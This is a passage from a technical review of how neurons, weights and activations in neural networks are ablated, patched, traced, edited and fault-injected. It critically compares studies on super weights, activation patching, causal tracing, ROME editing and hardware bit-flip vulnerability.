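The researchers define a neuron by its layer and its index within that layer, which doesn't explain their total neuron count. However, the proportions they publish for several models fit a simple calculation. In Qwen2.5-72B, the components inside the layers output about 10 million numbers per token, and multiplying that by roughly 115 token positions gives 1.1 billion. If they calculated the total this way, they counted each neuron again for every token, although they describe the passage as only 30 tokens long. Three out of 10 million would be a fairer description, and it is still a tiny fraction.

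The kind of neuron silenced matters more than the number. Most of the critical neurons are outputs of down projections, mainly in the first and last layers. Such a "neuron" is a channel value y_i, not a hidden activation h_j, so silencing it removes everything that one MLP adds to one channel. In Llama-7B, silencing channel 3,968 at the output of the layer 2 MLP would remove the super weight's contribution to that channel, along with the smaller contributions of all the other hidden neurons. The searches for super weights and for critical neurons may therefore have found the same large activations. Both studies include Phi-3-mini, so comparing their coordinates for that model would test this.

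Qin and colleagues argue that their finding is fundamentally different from the one about super weights, partly because removing super weights only reduces accuracy, while silencing the neurons they identified destroys language ability. But zeroing one weight in Mistral-7B made its perplexity infinite, which contradicts their claim about super weights.

The down projections seem to be special in the models tested. Silencing the 1,000 highest-scoring attention outputs in Llama-3.2-3B raised perplexity only from 13.5 to 14.8. Silencing the same number in the gate and up projections raised it to 498, which is severe but far below the 387,000 from silencing the four critical neurons.

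### Models that also process images

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, extended the search to two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP, which answer questions about pictures. They asked both models to describe the object in photographs from ten categories, and measured perplexity and the CLIP score, which rates how well a text matches an image. Silencing four down-projection outputs, two in layer 1 and two in layer 30, raised LLaVA's perplexity from between 2 and 3 to more than 10,000. The same four outputs were critical for every category, and once the model collapsed, it also failed on prompts without an image.

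Faults in five gate-projection outputs had a similar effect, so the damage doesn't have to occur in the down projection. A super activation would explain this, because silencing a hidden neuron's gate sets h_j to zero, and a large weight multiplied by h_j then contributes nothing.

InstructBLIP appeared much more robust, because at least 1,000 neurons had to be silenced before it collapsed. That number may reflect the search method more than the model's robustness. Lu and colleagues ranked LLaVA's neurons by activation size alone, but for InstructBLIP they multiplied activation size by the gradient. InstructBLIP's language model is a fine-tuned version of Llama-7B, in which Yu and colleagues had found a single weight whose removal was enough to disable the model. Unless fine-tuning removed that dependence, the ranking probably placed the critical neurons far down the list. Lu and colleagues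 acknowledge that their sets may not be minimal. Zeroing the known super weight in InstructBLIP would quickly test whether the dependence remains.

Damage to the vision components, by contrast, left the models able to write with little change in perplexity, but their descriptions no longer matched the pictures. This required silencing 17–30% of the neurons in LLaVA's vision encoder, which processes the image, but only 0.3–1.6% of the InstructBLIP component that connects images to the language model.

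In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many alternative MLPs, called experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that these models also depend heavily on a very small number of experts.

### A weight error is multiplied by the activation it meets

The most direct explanation for these extreme effects comes from the arithmetic of a layer. If a fault changes a weight by ΔW, and that weight multiplies an activation x, the layer's output changes by

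Δy = x · ΔW.

Removing a weight changes the output by the weight times the activation it multiplies, so weight size alone is a poor guide to the effect. Removing a weight of 2 that multiplies an activation of 0.1 changes the output by 0.2, while removing a weight of 0.8 that multiplies an activation of 500 changes it by 400. This would explain why removing a model's largest weights can be harmless while removing a smaller one is critical.

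The same calculation applies to accidental hardware errors. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) flipped random bits in OPT-125M, a small language model with weights stored as 8-bit integers. Each bit had a 0.03% chance of flipping, so each trial flipped roughly 200,000 of the about 680 million bits in the layers tested. Perplexity stayed near normal in most trials, but it exceeded 100 in 26 out of 500 and reached 6,442 in the worst.

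Liu and Chen replayed the flips from representative failures one by one and found single flips that could cause the collapse alone. The affected weights all multiplied the same incoming activation, channel 706, which reached about 6 in a layer where the surrounding channels usually lay between −0.2 and 0.2. An error in a weight that multiplies channel 706 at its peak therefore changes the layer's output at least 30 times as much as an equal error in a weight that multiplies a channel within that usual range.

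A large activation can't be the only condition for failure. The first MLP matrix in that layer has 3,072 weights that multiply channel 706. If flipping the highest bit of any one of them were enough, about 60% of the trials should have failed, but only 5% did. The formula gives the size of the error at one layer's output. Whether that error ruins the prediction also depends on which hidden neuron receives it and what later layers do with that neuron's output.

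Single-bit errors also harm some models more than others. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) compared Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B and found Gemma the least affected overall. They hypothesize that differences in activation outliers partly explain this. They tested bits they expected to be damaging, so their results don't show how often a random error would disable a model.

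### Are the critical neurons just outliers?

Qin and colleagues say they have ruled this out. They repeated the ablation with numbers stored in 16, 32 and 64 bits and got almost identical results. In Llama-3.2-1B, perplexity rose to 1.59 million at every precision. They also found no infinite or undefined values inside the models.

These tests rule out rounding errors and numerical overflow, but not large activations, because an activation of 1,000 has the same value at all three precisions, and setting it to zero has the same effect at each.

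Another of their experiments is better evidence against the outlier explanation. In three of the largest models, they ranked neurons by activation size and silenced up to 1,000 of them, which raised perplexity much less than silencing the few critical neurons did. The critical neurons therefore can't simply be the ones with the largest activations in that ranking. But the researchers' own score also favours large activations. A neuron scores 1,000 if noise reduces its activation from 1,000 to zero, but only 1 if noise reduces it from 1 to zero. And in LLaVA, Lu and colleagues found critical neurons by activation size alone. Publishing the normal activations of the critical neurons beside those of other neurons would largely resolve the question.

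Qin and colleagues also multiplied the critical activations by different factors, mainly to confirm that zero was the most harmful choice. Perplexity depended on the factor in a surprising way:

| Factor | Llama-3.3-70B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (normal) | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0 | 3.85 million | 21,948 |
| −1 | 25.8 | 126 |

Reversing the sign of the activations did far less harm than removing them, even though it moves each activation twice as far from its normal value. This fits the outlier explanation well and suggests that the models depend mostly on these activations being large, whatever their sign, and less on the exact values that reach the later layers.

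One possible mechanism is the rescaling that language models apply before each attention layer and MLP, which divides a token's list of channel values by their root mean square. If a list has 4,096 channels and every value has a size of 1 except for a single 1,000, the root mean square is about 15.7. Without the outlier it is 1, so the other channels reach the next layer almost 16 times as large as usual. Changing 1,000 to −1,000 leaves the divisor unchanged, because squaring removes the sign.

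Qin and colleagues report no effect of rescaling, but their tests are weak. They removed the rescaling from one place at a time in Llama-3.2-1B, and silencing the critical neurons still caused a collapse. But the model kept its other rescaling steps, and they don't report the altered models' perplexity with those neurons intact. They also report that silencing the neurons changed the rescaling values by exactly zero in every layer. A model whose predictions have collapsed must have different activations somewhere, so they may have compared the fixed weights of the rescaling steps, which silencing neurons cannot change.

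Another candidate, suggested for future work, is the attention sink, a token that receives much of the attention even though it contributes little information. It is often the first token in the text. If a large activation marks that token, removing the activation could redirect attention throughout the model.

### Does a total collapse reveal a role?

Qin and colleagues conclude that the critical neurons control core language functions rather than particular tasks. Every task failed, which supports the claim that the neurons are not specific to particular tasks. Showing that they control core language functions requires evidence about what they compute.

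Zeroing these weights and activations shows that the model needs them, but it reveals little about their role because the damage isn't selective. The bed unit in the scene classifier was easier to interpret because silencing it mainly harmed the classification of scenes that contain beds.

The text a collapsed model produces is also weak evidence of what caused the collapse, because repetition seems to be a common result of severe damage, whatever its source. Llama-3.3-70B repeated backslashes after Qin and colleagues silenced its critical neurons, and Llama-3.2-3B repeated a fragment of a word. Rubey and colleagues saw agents repeat a single token after random weight faults unrelated to these neurons.

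Apple proposes a more specific role for the super activation, which is that it normally suppresses stopwords, very common words such as "the" and "of". The evidence is that after a super weight is removed, the model gives much more probability to stopwords and less to words that carry meaning. But a model would also predict stopwords if it had lost track of the context and could rely only on how common each word is. A useful control would be an equally damaging fault in another part of the model. If that fault raised the probability of stopwords just as much, the shift would be a general sign of damage.

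Milder faults could be more informative. Wang and colleagues found single-bit errors that reduced Llama-2-7B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions by less than a tenth but made it give the same answer, most often "A", to more than half of them. Such a specific change suggests that the errors biased the model towards one letter without destroying the knowledge it needs to answer the questions.

Qin and colleagues' experiments include similar intermediate states. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the probability of "Paris" as the capital of France was 0.74 with one critical neuron silenced, 0.46 with two, and 0.000005 with all three. With two silenced, the model still works well enough for researchers to compare its predictions token by token with those of the normal model. If its predictions worsened mainly on one kind of token, such as names or the first words of sentences, researchers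 would learn more about the neurons' role than they do from the collapse.

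## Replacing a unit's value with one from another input

Many units are rarely zero in normal use. Setting them to zero may therefore make a network fail because the value is unfamiliar, even if little information was lost. In Llama-3.3-70B, setting the critical neurons to zero destroyed the model's performance, while reversing their signs did far less harm, so the damage depended heavily on the replacement value. To keep that value realistic, researchers who study language models often take it from a run on another input.

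### Lost information and misleading information

Suppose a unit has the value 10 on French text and 20 on English text, and the model reads equal amounts of both. Setting the unit to 0 gives later layers a value they never received in training, and so does setting it to the average, 15. A value taken from a random text is one they did receive, but half the time it comes from the wrong language, and the model may then treat an English sentence as French. All three replacements remove the unit's information about the current text's language, and they may also add false information.

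Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the first effect deletion and the second spoofing. They argue that a unit's importance should reflect only deletion, so they replace its value with the constant that does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimizes the average over inputs x of L(output on x with the unit set to a, normal output on x).

Here L measures how far the model's predictions move. No replacement chosen without regard to the input, whether zero, the average or a value taken from a randomly chosen input, can do less harm on average than a*, the best constant. A random replacement's average loss is an average of the losses from many constants, so it can't be lower than the loss from a*. If one of these replacements does more harm than a*, missing information can't explain the difference, because a* carries no information about the input either.

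There is no formula for a*, so a program has to search for it. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the unit's average and adjusts the value by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps. It stops early if 150 steps bring no improvement on held-out prompts.

Li and Janson compared the replacements in GPT-2 small on the name task from the self-repair experiments, where the right answer is the name that appears only once. They ablated each attention head and MLP separately. One of their replacements came from the same prompt with different names, which changes the names but keeps the sentence structure. They regard it as the best of the earlier methods where a suitable second prompt exists, and used it as a reference:

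| Replacement value | Effect of the optimal constant as a share of this replacement's effect (median) | Rank correlation with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Average over prompts | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Value from a random prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |
| Value from the same prompt with other names (reference) | 88.9% | 1 |

Li and Janson attribute nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component in this task to the misleading value. Zeroing also ranks the components quite differently from the reference.

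The optimal constant can supply anything that a component contributes equally on every prompt of the task, so the measured effect leaves that contribution out. For example, a head that always raises the scores of all names by the same amount would have a measured effect of zero, although the model might not produce a name at all without it. The constant may also be a value that the unit never has on real text, so a small effect doesn't prove that the network was in a normal state.

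The choice of replacement value also affects how good a circuit looks. A circuit is a set of connections that researchers believe is enough for a task, and they test it by ablating all the other connections. Other researchers had worked out a circuit for the name task by hand. With three of the replacement methods, Li and Janson found circuits with fewer connections and 84–85% less loss than the handmade one. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss. They infer that misleading values from the ablated connections had made the handmade circuit look worse than it was.

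### Patching one pair of prompts

Activation patching borrows the replacement from a prompt chosen to differ in one respect. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Take the first as the normal prompt and the second as the corrupted one. To find out where the model represents the landmark, an experimenter can proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt and save its activations.
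2. Run it on the Louvre prompt and record the logits of "Rome" and "Paris".
3. Run it on the Louvre prompt again, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of one MLP at the landmark's last token, with the saved one.
4. Record the two logits again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every layer and token position of interest.

The two landmarks should take up the same number of tokens, so that each position in one prompt has a counterpart in the other. Write D for the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". The usual score is the share of the difference between the two prompts that the patch restores:

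(D patched − D corrupted) / (D normal − D corrupted).

If D is 3 on the Colosseum prompt, −5 on the Louvre prompt and 1 after the patch, the score is 6/8, or 0.75.

The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Both prompts are in English and both need a location to complete them, so a component that responds only to these shared features has nearly the same activation in both runs, and patching it changes little. Zeroing that component would remove its contribution and might greatly impair the model's output. To find where the model represents the language, an experimenter could patch in activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt. Comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" would show where the model represents the type of fact requested.

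Steps 1 to 5 put normal values into a corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. Denoising tests whether the patched activation is sufficient to restore the answer. Noising does the reverse, putting a value from the Louvre prompt into the Colosseum run to test whether the normal activation is necessary.

### Why the two directions disagree

As the max and min examples showed, noising one unit at a time misses redundant units, and denoising one at a time misses units that must be active together. The two directions also give different results because later activations contain the output of earlier computation. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". The corrupted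 prompt is two random words.

| Activation patched | Noising: does the answer fail? | Denoising: does the answer return? |
|---|---|---|
| Representation of "Nobel" | Yes | No |
| Representation of "Peace" | Yes | No |
| Output of the head | Yes | No |
| Output of the neuron | Yes | Yes |

Restoring the head's output fails because the neuron also depends on "Peace", which is still replaced by a random word. Restoring the neuron's output works because the saved value already reflects both words and the head's output. Denoising therefore finds a point that all the necessary information has reached, which may be well after the point where the model did the computation. In the extreme case, restoring everything at the last token after the last layer brings back the full answer for any task.

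Patching single connections can recover the missing steps. In this circuit, denoising two connections, from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron, can restore the answer. To keep the answer while noising everything else, an experimenter has to leave three connections normal, these two and the one from the head to the neuron.

### Tracing a fact through GPT-2 XL

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used denoising to study where a language model recalls a fact. They gave the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL 1,000 factual prompts, such as one asking which city the Space Needle is in. They corrupted each prompt by adding random noise to the lists of numbers that represent the subject's tokens, rather than by writing a second prompt. The noise was three times as large as the normal variation in those numbers. They then restored one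 internal state at a time to its value from the normal run, and called this procedure causal tracing.

The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the model's full state after layer 15 at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the drop. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. States near the end of the network at the prompt's last token also had large effects, but any successful prediction has to pass through those states.

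To test how the restored states affect the answer, Meng and colleagues also restored a state at the subject's last token while holding the later MLPs at that token to their values from the noisy run. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention in the same way produced no such contrast. So the early states help mainly through the middle MLPs, and this result is better evidence of those MLPs' role than their restoration scores alone.

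Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject at the subject's last token, and that attention later copies the results to the end of the prompt. They tested this with ROME, which edits one weight matrix in a chosen MLP so that the model retrieves a different fact about the subject. After such an edit, the model might place the Space Needle in Paris. On 10,000 test questions, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

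### Noise and replaced words point to different components

Random noise may itself put a model in an unnatural state. To test whether this affects the results, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared noise with replacing the key words by similar ones. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, they used 145 pairs of prompts and restored five neighbouring MLPs at a time at the subject's last token. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hardly visible with replaced words. The peak was two to five times as high with noise, depending on how many layers they restored together.

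They also tried to rediscover the handmade circuit for the name task in GPT-2 small. They corrupted the second mention of the repeated name, either by adding noise or by writing the other name there, and restored one attention head at a time over 500 prompts. A head counted as found if its effect lay at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. Measured by the probability of the right name, the results were:

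| Type of head | Found with replaced names | Found with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the right name | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Detect that a name is repeated | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Steer the copying heads away from the repeated name | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Lower the score of the right name | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Detect repeated patterns | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Each method found six of the 13 heads, with at most four in common. Both missed most of the copying heads, which act directly on the answer. When Zhang and Nanda instead corrupted the two names in the first half of the sentence, almost all versions of the method found all three copying heads. Which word they corrupted therefore mattered at least as much as how they corrupted it.

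On normal prompts, the copying heads gave the right name an average attention of 0.58. After a name replacement they behaved the same way, but with the two names' roles exchanged. With noise, they divided their attention between the names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the heads that steer them recovered the whole difference between the names' logits after a replacement (a score of 1.04), but only about half of it after noise (0.49). The noise had evidently disturbed more than the information about which name was repeated. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and don't dismiss results obtained with noise. In some arithmetic tasks, replacing words gave a sharper peak than adding noise.

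The strength of the noise is also hard to choose. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a model may still give the right answer with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used. Li and Janson repeated causal tracing in GPT-2 XL with an optimal constant in place of the subject's token representations. The average probability of the right answer fell from 30.6% to 12.3% with noise and to 8.7% with the constant, so noise left more information about the subject in place. Restoring attention layers 30–34 at the prompt's last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant and at most 20.2% with noise. Restoring groups of layers centred on layers 15 to 23, which probably matter little at that token, recovered an average of 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The constant therefore distinguished the layers more clearly, but this comparison concerns attention at the last token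 and doesn't settle the dispute about the MLPs.

The map of factual recall also depends on how many layers are restored at once. When Zhang and Nanda restored a group of MLPs together, the peak was 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the effects of restoring them one by one. Restoring single layers produced only a weak peak. The joint effect comes from the whole group, so it can't show that the group's middle layer is important.

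The choice of measure also affects the result. With noise, the effects at the subject's last token added up to 1.74 times those at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 0.77 times when measured by the difference in logits. The special importance of the last token, a central part of Meng and colleagues' hypothesis, was therefore much clearer when measured by probability.

Probability can exaggerate or hide an effect because it doesn't rise in proportion to the logit. If a component adds 2 to the logit of an answer, the probability can rise from 27% to 73%, or from 0.2% to 1.5%. In the name task, replacing the name had already reduced the right name's probability to 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. One such head lowered it by 0.022, which was too little to count as a detection. The difference in logits did reveal this head. But a patch that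 simply breaks the model may lower the wrong answer's logit and so seem to help by that measure. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the logits of both answers separately.

### Finding a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues chose where to edit by averaging their traces over many facts. If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, an edit should work best in the layers with the strongest trace for that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this with 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J completes correctly. Many of these facts had their strongest traces outside layers 4–9, the layers where editing methods usually work.

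For each fact, they used ROME to insert a false answer at one of several layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. An edit that raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.98 scores 0.97/0.99, or 98%. The correlation between the strength of the trace and the success of the edit was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success. Adding the strength of the trace increased this to 94.8%.

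These percentages overstate the case against tracing. Edits scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation in scores probably comes from the difference between the last layer and the others, leaving little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all these tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. One of the largest gains, about 3 points, came from an artificial task that used the same noisy input as causal tracing.

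Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model gathers in others, much as a printer can change a news story that a reporter wrote. Causal tracing would then still show which activations carry a fact in the unedited model, but it would not show where to intervene. They conclude that a successful edit may add no evidence about where the model stores a fact.

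*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads. Earlier researchers had made the model more truthful by shifting the activations of the 16 heads that best distinguished true answers from false ones. The same kind of shift in 16 random heads usually had no noticeable effect, which seemed to confirm that the chosen heads were special. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, the random heads worked about as well as the chosen ones, and both sets worked nearly as well as retraining the output weights of all the heads. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that were enough on their own, none of which distinguished true answers from false ones well.

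This result is less of a problem for activation patching than for editing. A patch can insert only a value that the unit had on another prompt, while a trained edit can write anything that later layers respond to, including signals the unit never normally sends. A successful patch therefore shows that a signal the unit produces is enough to change the answer, whereas a successful edit shows that the rest of the model can be controlled from that place.

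In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) agree that tracing effects on the output is a poor guide to editing. In Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, editing the components this method found was often no better than updating the whole model. They attribute this to the method's focus on the final answer, which favours components that extract and format a fact over those that look it up.

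Guo and colleagues therefore searched for the lookup stage directly. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained simple classifiers to read the sport from the model's activations after each layer, and chose the MLPs in the layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose sharply. For more varied facts, they patched single connections to find MLPs that affect the answer through the components that extract it. After edits to these MLPs, the old answer was less likely to return than after edits elsewhere, both when they asked a multiple-choice question and when they retrained the model on half of the edited facts and tested it on the rest.

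The disagreement with Hase and colleagues is therefore smaller than it looks. They mainly tested whether an edit changed the answer to the original prompt, and ROME could change it from almost any layer. Guo and colleagues mainly tested whether the old fact could still be recovered, which did depend on the edit's location. Their comparisons also included randomly chosen MLPs, so the advantage doesn't come simply from editing MLPs and leaving attention alone.

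### How models recover from damaged prompts

Patching can also show how the effects of a damaged prompt spread through a model that may still answer correctly. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained a 10-layer transformer without MLPs to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then corrupted some of the numbers in new sequences. They also replaced words or shuffled letters in questions given to five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In both experiments, they put activations from the undamaged prompt into the run on the damaged one, separately for damaged and undamaged positions.

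In the first layer of the small model, patching a damaged position changed the logit of the correct answer about 20 times as much as patching an undamaged one. By the fourth or fifth layer, patching undamaged positions had the larger effect, and in late layers almost all of the effect came from patching the final position. The language models showed the same sequence, but the depth at which undamaged positions began to have the larger effect varied with the task.

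Both ends of this pattern follow from the design of a transformer. Before the first attention layer, undamaged positions have identical activations in both runs, so patching them can't change anything. After the last layer, only the final position determines the prediction. The informative finding is that, in the layers between, patching undamaged positions came to have a larger effect than patching damaged ones, even when Garg and Beck left out the final position. Other parts of the prompt must carry some of the effect of the damage.

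Garg and Beck's measure doesn't establish their interpretation that the pattern shows where repair occurs in the model. They averaged the absolute change in the logit, which doesn't distinguish patches that help from patches that harm. A patch also has no effect where the model has already recovered its normal activation, so a large effect may indicate damage that remains.

They also tried to predict failures before the model answers, using a simple classifier on the activations at the prompt's last position after the first block. Given one prompt on which a language model failed and one on which it succeeded, the classifier assigned the higher risk to the prompt that failed about 78% of the time. A system could use this score to decide when to ask the user for a cleaner prompt. However, the 78% figure combines lightly and heavily damaged prompts, so the classifier may have partly measured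 how damaged each prompt was.

In another test, Garg and Beck inserted only part of the difference between the normal and damaged activations. With a quarter of the difference, the gradient predicted the change in the logit well, whether or not the model had recovered. With the full difference, the prediction errors in the final layer were six to eight times as large for prompts where the model failed.

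## How well gradients and relevance scores predict a fault's effect

Predicting a fault's effect from gradients takes less compute than injecting the fault. Its main weakness is that the predictions get worse as the inserted change grows, as Garg and Beck found in their last test.

### From a gradient to a predicted loss change

Suppose a fault changes an activation from a to a + δ. If the loss L varies smoothly with the activation, then

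L(a + δ) − L(a) ≈ gδ + ½hδ²,

where g is the gradient and h is the curvature, the rate at which the gradient itself changes. Silencing the unit means δ = −a. The predicted loss change is then −ag to first order, and the curvature adds ½ha².

The formula shows why a steep gradient alone doesn't make a unit important. If one unit has an activation of 0.1 and a gradient of −5, and another has an activation of 10 and a gradient of −0.2, the first gradient is 25 times as steep. But silencing the first unit should raise the loss by only 0.5, compared with 2 for the second.

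The formula also uses only the network's behavior close to the current activation. For example, a network that outputs ReLU(a − 3) gives zero until a reaches 3, and then its output rises by 1 for each unit increase in a. At a = 2 the gradient is 0, so the formula predicts that no fault will have any effect, yet a fault that sets a to 10,000 raises the output to 9,997. At a = 5 the gradient is 1, so the formula predicts that zeroing the activation will lower the output by 5, but the output only falls from 2 to 0. The curvature term doesn't correct either prediction, because the function is straight around both points and h is therefore 0.

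Integrated gradients methods solve the problem by adding up the gradient in small steps from the old value to the new one. As the value goes from 5 to 0, the gradient is 1 for the first two units and 0 for the other three, which gives the correct drop of 2. But each step needs a forward and a backward pass, while injecting the fault and measuring its effect exactly takes only one forward pass.

### Bounds on the damage

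Some researchers have looked for an upper limit on the damage instead of an estimate. Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues (2020), in *HarDNN*, a study of feature maps by the first author of PyTorchFI, use a bound that Sakr and colleagues developed for rounding errors. It applies to random noise of variance σ² in a set of activations. Write z_i for the score of class i and w for the class that wins in the undamaged run. Then

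P(mismatch) ≤ σ² × average over images of Σ_i [ Σ_a (∂(z_i − z_w)/∂a)² / (z_i − z_w)² ],

where i runs over the losing classes and a over the corrupted activations. The top of the fraction measures how strongly the noise moves the gap between two scores, and the bottom is the squared size of that gap. Suppose there are two classes with scores of 12.0 and 9.5, and one noisy activation that moves the gap by 0.5 for each unit of change. With a noise variance of 1, the chance of a mismatch is at most 0.25/6.25, or 4%.

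This bound holds only if the noise is small enough for the gradients to describe its effect. For example, a class score of ReLU(a − 3) has a gradient of zero at a = 2, so the bound would rule out a mismatch no matter how strong the noise was.

A second kind of bound holds for faults of any size. *Automated design of error-resilient and hardware-efficient deep neural networks* (Schorn, Elsken and colleagues, 2019) describes how El Mhamdi and Guerraoui derived limits on the spread of errors from neurons that fall silent or send arbitrary values. The limits depend on the Lipschitz constant of the activation function, which is the largest factor by which the function can magnify a change in its input. If this constant is K, an error of size e in one neuron's output changes the output of a neuron in the next layer by at most K × |weight| × e. If the faulty neuron falls silent, e can't exceed its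 largest normal activation, but if it sends arbitrary values, e has no limit unless the number format or the hardware imposes one.

ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the bound holds in both cases where the gradient failed. Changing a from 2 to 10,000 changes ReLU(a − 3) by 9,997, within the bound of 9,998. Changing a from 5 to 0 changes it by 2, within the bound of 5.

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui found that errors spread less with a low Lipschitz constant and with many neurons per layer. The second result makes sense if the weights shrink as the layer grows, because one faulty neuron then supplies a smaller part of every sum. Worst-case bounds on this spread are loose because they compound from layer to layer. If each of ten layers could at most double an error, the bound would allow it to grow 1,024-fold, although ReLU and pooling erase most errors in practice. Such a bound can support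 a safety guarantee, but it is a poor way to compare the importance of two units.

### Ranking feature maps without injecting faults

HarDNN offers the most direct comparison between injected faults and scores that need no injection. Mahmoud and colleagues wanted to duplicate only the most vulnerable feature maps of a classifier, so that a mismatch between the two copies would reveal a hardware error. They defined the vulnerability of a map as

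(its share of the network's arithmetic) × (the chance that a fault in one of its activations spoils the answer).

They studied 11 combinations of network and dataset, seven of them on ImageNet and the rest on two sets of small photographs. They used three fault models, each of which corrupts one activation in a map:

- a random decimal number within the range of values that the map normally produces
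- a random 8-bit whole number, in a network that stores activations in that format
- one flipped bit in such a number

Single bit flips caused fewer errors overall than random values. But each map's share of the total vulnerability was almost identical under all three fault models, so Mahmoud and colleagues used only bit flips afterwards. All three fault models keep the corrupted value within or close to the map's normal range, so the shares may differ for extreme values such as 10,000.

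They estimated the second factor by injection in two ways, by counting mismatches and by averaging the absolute loss change. They also tried six scores that need no faults. These are the running times for ResNet50, which has 26,560 feature maps:

| Score for a feature map | Hours |
|---|---|
| Injected mismatches or loss change, about 2,000 faults per map | 35.5 |
| Largest activation | 2.5 |
| Range of activations | 2.5 |
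| Average overall size of the map's activations | 0.02 |
| Average absolute gradient | 2.5 |
| Noise gain (the average in the noise bound) | 15.4 |
| Noise gain with each squared gradient multiplied by the squared activation | 17.0 |

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the scores by sorting the maps from most to least vulnerable under each one and plotting the cumulative share of total vulnerability. They based the reference curve on the loss changes that injected faults caused on held-out images. The distance between two curves is their average vertical gap, on a scale where total vulnerability is 1.

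Ranking maps by injected loss change on the other images gave an average distance of 0.004 from the reference, and ranking them by injected mismatches gave 0.006. The reference also used injected loss change, so the 0.004 mainly shows that injection gives nearly the same ranking on new images. The gradient was the best of the six scores that need no injection, with a distance of 0.067. A designer who protects maps in gradient order therefore covers about 7 percentage points less of the vulnerability, on average, than one who follows the reference.

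The gradient recovers most of the ranking, since a random order would do much worse. On average, about 30% of the maps accounted for 76% of a network's vulnerability, while a random 30% would account for only about 30%. Averaged over the whole curve, a random order would differ from the reference by at least 0.23.

Whether the gradient is worth the loss of accuracy depends on how many faults the alternative needs. Since most faults don't change the network's answer, counting mismatches takes many more injections than averaging the change in loss. On ResNet50, 256 injections per map gave nearly the same ranking as 2,048 (a distance below 0.002), which would cut the time from 35.5 hours to about 4.4. That is less than twice the 2.5 hours the gradient takes. The gap is wider on GoogLeNet, with about one hour for the shorter injection campaign and 0.08 hours for the gradient. Some of these times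 probably reflect the software more than the method. According to the paper's formula for computing time, finding the largest activation should take as long as measuring the average activation size, but on ResNet50 it took over 100 times as long.

Surprisingly, the plain gradient did better than the noise gain, which is based on a theory. This may be because the noise gain divides by the squared gap between scores. An image with a gap of 0.1 counts 10,000 times as much as one with a gap of 10, so a few borderline images may determine the ranking. Based on the formula gδ, the plain gradient could also be improved by multiplying each map's gradient by the typical size of the fault, which depends on the map's range. None of the six scores does this.

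The ranking works well for protecting a chip, since covering 90% of the errors in SqueezeNet took less than 30% extra computation. It has the same weaknesses as the layer scores of Debnath and colleagues when used as evidence of what the maps do. A map can rank highly because it takes a lot of arithmetic to compute. The ranking also uses the absolute change in loss, so a fault that lowers the loss by making the network more confident in the right answer counts as much as one that raises the loss by the same amount.

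### Dividing the output among the units

Relevance and conductance measure how much of the actual output each unit supplied, rather than how the output would change after a fault.

Layer-wise relevance propagation begins with an amount of relevance at the output and passes it backwards, layer by layer. It is best known as a way of drawing heat maps over an image, but it gives every hidden neuron a score on the way. If neuron j has relevance R_j, its input neuron i receives

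R_(i←j) = R_j × z_ij / Σ_i z_ij, where z_ij = activation of i × weight from i to j.

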